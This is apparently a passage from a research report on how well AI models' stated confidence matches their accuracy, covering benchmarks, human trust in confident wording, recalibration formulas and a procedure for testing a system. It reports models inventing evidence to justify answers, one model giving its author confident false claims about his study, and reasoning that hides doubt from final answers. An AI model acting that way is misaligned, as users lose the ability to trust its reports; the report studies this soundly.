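The single human volunteer shows more clearly that accuracy and well-judged confidence can differ. With internet access and one minute per question, this person got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. Stating 70.5% confidence on every question would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's ability to tell good answers from bad ones lowered the score by 0.103. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 0.143 − 0.103 = 0.040. The volunteer got fewer answers right than Gemini but was better at judging which ones to doubt. One person's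 results are weak evidence about people in general, though.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the right figure for a guess, but they were correct far more often than that, perhaps because the wording of the options hinted at the answer. Underconfidence is a safer mistake than overconfidence, and these results show that models can state low confidence when a question is obviously unanswerable.

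Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the test is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, meaning that they fixed their plans before collecting data. They found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. A model can produce it by stating similar confidence whatever the difficulty, which is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

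Humanity's Last Exam is hard by design, because it includes only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Models state their confidence in each answer. The benchmark's calibration error is similar to the ECE, but uses the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points.

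The table shows part of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard as of 24 November 2026. The last column shows the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence on every question.

| Place by accuracy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| 6 | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
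| 10 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| 20 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| 55 | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |

Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* article lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in third place, GPT-5.4 Pro in sixth and Claude Opus 4.7 in tenth. Gemini's calibration error is only three points lower than a model would get by always being certain. The second-place model has nearly the same accuracy but less than half the calibration error, so a model can answer hard questions without being this overconfident.

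Calibration error fell from above 80 in early 2025 to 39 for the leader, mostly because the leader answers more questions correctly, which leaves less room for overconfidence. A model with the leader's accuracy that was always certain would have an error of 45, only six points worse. The model in twentieth place is far less accurate than the leader but has a smaller calibration error.

Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key may exaggerate these errors, because a model that confidently gives a right answer can be marked wrong. An independent investigation, reported by Wikiwand, suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's makers partly confirmed this and have since maintained a version that they update. The newest models also know much more. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered 80% of a refined set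 of 1,000 of these questions, but that figure doesn't measure its stated confidence.

### Stated confidence after a search

In ordinary work, the answer is often in a document that the model first has to find. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, including credit memos, committee minutes and investment rules. One leading model from each of six companies was given tools for searching and reading files. In the "clean" condition, the model had only the documents that contained the answer, while in the "buried" condition it had the whole collection. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

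GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 used the scale very differently.

| Model and condition | Confidence stated | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | below 90 | 5 | 81.6 | 20% |
| Fable 5, clean | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5 | 95% |
| Fable 5, clean | below 90 | 26 | 81.5 | 69% |
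| Fable 5, buried | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5 | 89% |
| Fable 5, buried | below 90 | 37 | 76.6 | 62% |

With the clean documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer, and about one in six was wrong. A user who checked only answers below 90% would have checked none of its answers. With Fable, the same user would have checked 26 of 123 answers, including 8 of the 13 that were wrong.

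GPT-5.6 Sol stayed just as confident when its search was cut short. In 25 attempts in the buried condition, it ran out of search budget and had to answer with what it had found. Only 11 of those answers were right. It stated a confidence below 90% for only five answers in the whole condition, so it must have stated 90% or more for at least 20 of these 25.

Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the buried condition came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. But the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their form, for example "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading lowered the share to about 50%. Sánchez concludes that there were many confident errors under every scoring he tried, but he considers the exact share uncertain.

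No model abstained either, but this is weak evidence of what they would do if abstaining were allowed, because the format required an answer each time and abstaining earned no credit. A model could express doubt only through the confidence figure, and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly did so.

### How confident errors arise

A model can give a confident wrong answer because it guessed, failed to find the relevant evidence, or made up an observation. The user sees the same fluent reply in each case, but each problem needs a different remedy.

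The simplest kind of confident wrong answer is a guess made when the model should have abstained. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer alone looks like a remembered fact, and we can tell the model was guessing only by asking more than once. More searching could help if the date is published somewhere, but otherwise the model should say it doesn't know.

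Missing evidence is harder to notice, because an answer can rest on real documents and still be wrong. Sánchez describes an analyst who must decide whether a fund may buy more of an investment. The answer depends on the version of the fund's rules in force on a certain date, the clause that limits large holdings, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. None of the three documents mentions the others. A model that finds an older version of the rules will have a clause, a limit and a calculation that are consistent with each other, and nothing in them will suggest that a newer version exists.

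All six models lost accuracy when the evidence was buried, with drops ranging from 4 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They still got 92% to 100% right on questions that Sánchez designed to need two linked look-ups, but 38% to 71% on those designed to need five. His test can't separate failing to find a document from misreading it, so some of these errors have other causes.

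In the remaining type of error, the model reports evidence that doesn't exist. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, studied this in August 2026 with 1,404 pairs of test cases built around simulated physical events. In one pair, based on a seesaw, the complete video shows the outcome and the other stops before it. In others, a wall hides the crucial moment, or the question asks about something that isn't there. A good model answers when it can see the outcome and abstains when it can't. The score captures both:

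Score = accuracy on answerable cases × (abstention rate on unanswerable cases − abstention rate on answerable cases)

A negative result counts as zero. A model that never abstains therefore scores zero however accurate it is, and so does one that always abstains. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 16 models, at 0.292, and abstained on about half of the unanswerable cases. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 70% of the answerable cases right but abstained on only 10% of the unanswerable ones, so it scored 0.064.

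Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of these answers described something the video didn't show. A user who asked the model to justify its answer would therefore have received false evidence for it.

At least part of the problem is that the models often answered even when they could detect that they had too little evidence. When the prompt told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, its abstention rate on unanswerable cases rose from 30% to 83%, with no loss of accuracy on answerable ones. In a smaller open model, a probe of the activations could distinguish answerable from unanswerable videos, with an AUROC of up to 0.91.

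Models can also invent facts about text. While helping Sánchez prepare his paper, Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of his results along with three unfounded claims about the study, including that it had no test of long chains of look-ups. It used the same tone for both, and he found the errors only by challenging inconsistencies and checking the documents. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that checking the numbers in a reply isn't enough to establish that the explanation is true.

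### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning helps most when the answer can be worked out from the question. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so the question is whether reasoning helps it recognise that it can't.

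On ConfidenceBench, more reasoning seemed to help up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high. Some of this gain may come from GPT-5 getting more answers right rather than better judging whether its answers are right.

In TRAPSBench, the effect of reasoning depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with reasoning (0.292) than without it (0.199). Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a smaller reasoning budget made almost no difference (0.197 against 0.199). The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored lower (0.180) than the ordinary one (0.246). In about a quarter of its unjustified answers, the reasoning version expressed doubt in its working but left it out of the final answer. Pramono and colleagues suspect that how developers train a model to reason matters more than whether it reasons.

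Training a model to reason does not by itself make its wording match its internal confidence either. Gani and colleagues compared two small models with versions of the same models trained to reason, and found no improvement. They also had another model rate how decisive the wording of each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, using examples based on how people perceive such phrases. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.67 on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time. It sounded about as decisive on Humanity's Last Exam, where it averaged 0.68 but was right only 6% of the time.

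### How people read confident wording

Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how people judge such answers in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). Participants read models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, participants estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

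Longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra text didn't make it more accurate. The models in these experiments are now old, but the effect concerns readers, who have changed less. It may matter more with reasoning models, which can produce pages of working. Gani and colleagues note that users often take such working as a sign of deliberation and competence. Someone who doubts an answer and asks the model for a fuller explanation may therefore end up trusting the answer more, whether or not it is right.

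## Making self-reports more informative

A self-report can improve in calibration (how close its probabilities are to the real success rates), discrimination (how well they separate likely successes from likely failures), or both. Users can change the question, supply more evidence or correct the probabilities afterwards, but retraining the model is usually up to the developer.

### Better questions

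The easiest change is to ask about a specific task instead of a field. "Are you good with contracts?" tends to get a general description, while someone can check the answer to "What is the probability that you will find every payment deadline in this contract?" Models in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted their own behaviour better when given the exact test questions than when given a description.

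Asking for a ranking can help when the user has only a rough description of the work. Blandfort and Pawar also had models choose which of two described situations would produce more of a behaviour. These choices had an average correlation of 0.22 with measured behaviour, probably because a model that answers "0%" to every question about its misconduct still has to pick one of the two. The advantage over stated rates disappeared once the models saw the exact questions. On academic subjects, the correlation was then 0.09 for comparisons and 0.43 for stated rates. A ranking also contains no probabilities, so it can't improve calibration.

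Asking an AI system about capable AI agents in general, rather than about "you", removes most of the flattering bias but doesn't make the typical error smaller. The answers also can't help a customer choose between two products, because they aren't about either one.

Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask for. In *Beyond Confidence* (May 2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including translation, physics and programming, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales. Besides confidence, there were three scales for competence (effort, ability and understanding) and three from research on human emotion (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals).

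Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted errors best, with lower effort predicting success. On the harder tasks, using the best scale for each model instead of confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 0.07 for proprietary models and 0.09 for open ones. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the scores are noisy and whichever of the seven scales scores best on one set of tasks will tend to score lower on the next.

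The emotional ratings added very little. Averaging the ratings gave an AUROC 0.07 to 0.12 lower than confidence alone, because uninformative ratings counted as much as good ones. Statistical programs that learned how much weight to give each rating beat confidence alone by 0.03 to 0.17, but they need a collection of marked answers to learn from.

The best scale also depended on the task. Effort was usually best for reasoning, while ability and confidence were more often best when the model had to recall a fact. Recalling a fact takes little effort whether or not the answer is right. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings, but an effort rating of 3 out of 10 isn't a probability, so users have to convert it before using it as one.

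Considering these scales before answering helped some models abstain. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35% if it first considered its confidence and 39% if it first considered effort. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52% to 53%, because it hardly ever declined.

Asking a better confidence question is sometimes enough to make a model's self-reports more informative. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked a GPT model for four possible answers and its confidence in each, the confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its ability rating.

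### A record of past results

A record of past results gives a model new facts about its performance, which rewording a question does not. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, an outside model interpreted such records better than the model they described. Finding the useful information in a record takes skill at spotting patterns rather than access to the model's internal states, so a user can give the record to whichever model analyses data best.

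*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found the same with exam questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether an answer was right, using both their own answers and each other's. Qwen was better at judging both its own answers and Llama's, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. When the researchers gave them only the questions, the two models did about equally well, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own success.

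Xiao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. For each new question, they found the five most similar past questions and added them to the prompt, along with the model's answers and whether each was right. When Qwen3 32B used these examples to judge Gemma 3 27B's answers, its discrimination improved (AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80), as did its calibration (expected calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.12). Smaller models gained little or nothing from the examples.

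With thousands of graded answers, a developer can train a separate program to judge whether a model's answers are correct. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. On new questions, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the models' own stated confidence. It also averaged 0.81 on 13 models that were not in its training data, including GPT-6 Astra.

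The program's input included labels naming the benchmark and the model, which ordinary users might not be able to provide. Without these labels, its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.81. Hayes and colleagues warn that its probabilities may be wrong on new kinds of data.

### Correcting the figures afterwards

If a model's probabilities are systematically wrong, a user can correct them without changing the model. The simplest method is to replace a stated probability with the success rate of similar past forecasts. In Khaitan and colleagues' study of open conjectures, the model gave eight conjectures probabilities between 80% and 89% and solved three. If it gives a similar conjecture 85%, the corrected figure is 3/8, or 37.5%.

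Eight cases leave a lot of doubt about that figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a success rate, and it works reasonably well for small samples:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three successes in eight trials, the interval runs from about 14% to 69%. This shows that 80% to 89% was too high, but the true rate is still very uncertain. More trials at the same success rate would narrow the interval.

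| Successes | Trials | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 14% to 69% |
| 15 | 40 | 24% to 53% |
| 33 | 88 | 28% to 48% |
| 135 | 360 | 33% to 43% |

It takes about 90 trials in the same band to get within ten percentage points either way, and about 360 to get within five. Only 8 of the 87 forecasts here fell in the same band, so collecting about 90 would take nearly a thousand conjectures.

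Platt scaling makes better use of a small record by fitting one curve to all the forecasts:

corrected p = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

The function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) converts a probability to log-odds, which can be any number, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back to a probability. The number a stretches or compresses the differences between forecasts, and b moves all the forecasts up or down. The fitted values of a and b are the ones that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

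Fitting this curve to the average forecast and success rate in each band of the conjecture data gives a ≈ 1.46 and b ≈ −3.14. A stated 82.5% has log-odds of 1.55, so the corrected log-odds are 1.46 × 1.55 − 3.14 = −0.88, which is a probability of 29%. A stated 52.5% becomes 5%. The curve's 29% is lower than the 37.5% from the band alone because the curve is also fitted to the low success rates in the other bands. We can't tell from the data which estimate is closer to the truth, but both are much better than 82.5%.

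The b term in Platt scaling matters when a model is confident and usually wrong. Temperature scaling, which researchers often use on token probabilities, is the same as Platt scaling with b set to zero when there are two outcomes. It can pull 95% towards 50% but never below it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on models such as Gemma 3 1B, which stated near-certainty while scoring close to chance. Temperature scaling reduced Gemma's ECE from 0.69 to 0.26, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.03.

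Platt scaling can't improve discrimination. As long as a is positive, a higher stated probability always becomes a higher corrected one, so the order of the tasks stays the same. When Hayes and colleagues applied it to models' stated confidence, the ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.03 and the AUROC stayed at 0.61.

The same limit applies to Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents. For GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches, Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.01, while telling the reviewer to look for bugs left it at 0.30. But the reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected estimates will mostly be close to the overall success rate of 35% and won't help much in finding the bad patches.

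Confidence scores can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) asked a small model to score its own answers to about 10,700 questions. Its ECE was 0.07, but it used only eight different scores, and they ranked right answers above wrong ones hardly more often than chance would. Accepting only answers that scored at least 0.5 would have kept nearly all of them, and 82% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 80% of all answers.

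Alves and Vermeersch also trained a probe on the model's activations. Its ECE was much worse, at 0.22, but its AUROC was 0.88. With the same cut-off, 95% of the accepted answers were correct, and they included 76% of all correct answers. Platt scaling could fix the probe's probabilities but not the ranking in the model's own scores.

A correction fitted to one model and one kind of task can make confidence estimates less accurate when applied to another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a test that set a to the square root of 3, a value from earlier research, and b to zero. The forecasts' Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), a single fitted curve was generally enough for two kinds of code revision, with the best ECE below 0.08, but on a third kind the best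 ECE generally stayed above 0.14.

A new model version also needs a new record, because a correction based on one model can be badly wrong for another. In the terminal tests, two models gave the same forecast for a task that one usually completed and the other never did. The new record doesn't have to be huge. When Hayes and colleagues applied their program to four models it had not seen before, 100 marked answers were enough to cut its ECE from 0.26 to 0.08.

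### Training for accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. Ordinary reasoning training rewards correct answers and ignores stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the reward for a correct answer but subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so rewarding accurate confidence doesn't have to make correct answers less frequent.

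A rule that rewards accurate probabilities can lack this second property if its penalties have no upper limit, as with the logarithmic score. If a right answer also earns one point, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50%, earns an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero. A model could therefore gain by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

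Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with accuracy almost unchanged. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, the new reward reduced the average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large calibration error for unfamiliar questions.

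A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts working or after it has an answer, and the two figures should measure different things. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. Before it starts, the right figure is 60% every time. Afterwards it is judging a particular answer, so the ideal figure is 100% for the six correct answers and 0% for the other four. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to give both figures, with the success rate as the target before reasoning and the correctness of the answer afterwards.

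For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, this method gave an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.09 and 0.75 for a reward like Damani's. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods were almost equal. To check that the targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. On mathematics, this barely changed the smaller model's ECE but raised the larger model's from 0.02 to 0.09. It also raised both models' ECE on all three sets of non-mathematical questions. Even with the original targets, the ECE was 0.30 or more on obscure factual questions, which both models answered correctly only 5% of the time.

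Training can appear to succeed without making a model's confidence more informative. With one method in the same comparison, the 30-billion-parameter model stated its confidence only before reasoning. It reached an ECE of 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. The model had apparently learned to give nearly the same figure for every question.

In September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues offered an explanation for such failures in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before this kind of training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model that almost never states 30% gets almost no chance to learn when 30% is right. When they trained Qwen3 8B with Damani's reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Its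 success rate was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

To fix this, they first teach the model to use the whole scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's correctness, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples at each target, but have it imitate reasoning only from correct answers.

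Adding this stage before training with Damani's reward reduced the average ECE on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On other subjects, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. By itself, however, the stage lowered the AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61. All three training studies used models with at most 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the leading systems would gain.

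### Testing a system on one's own tasks

A user who can't retrain a model can still check how far to trust its description of itself. The following test needs about 100 tasks and someone who can mark the results.

1. Ask the system to describe its strengths and weaknesses at the work in question, and turn each claim into a prediction that could fail. "Better at summarising contracts than at counting clauses" becomes a prediction about two success rates. With 50 tasks of each kind, a result of 80% against 60% is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

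2. Draw the tasks at random from real work, and write down what counts as success before the system sees them. Note the model version, settings, system prompt and tools, and keep them fixed.

3. Show the system each task in a new conversation and ask for its probability of success, telling it not to solve the task yet. Then run the task in a separate conversation, so that the forecast can't influence the work, and ask for its confidence in the result.

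4. Mark the work without looking at the stated probabilities. For agents, use the log and an independent test rather than the final report.

5. Calculate the overconfidence, AUROC and Brier score, separately for the forecasts and for the confidence afterwards. Compare each Brier score with r(1 − r), the score from giving the overall success rate r every time. With 50 successes and 50 failures, a measured AUROC of 0.65 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.76, so small differences between systems mean little.

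6. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, ignore the individual figures and plan with the overall success rate. If it is clearly higher, fit a Platt curve to half of the tasks and check it on the other half. Before accepting work above some cut-off without review, count the failures above it in the second half. Even 59 successes in a row only just support a claim of 95% reliability.

7. Repeat the test when the model version, the tools or the type of work changes. Providers can update a product without changing its name, so it is worth rerunning a few of the old tasks every month and comparing the results with the record.
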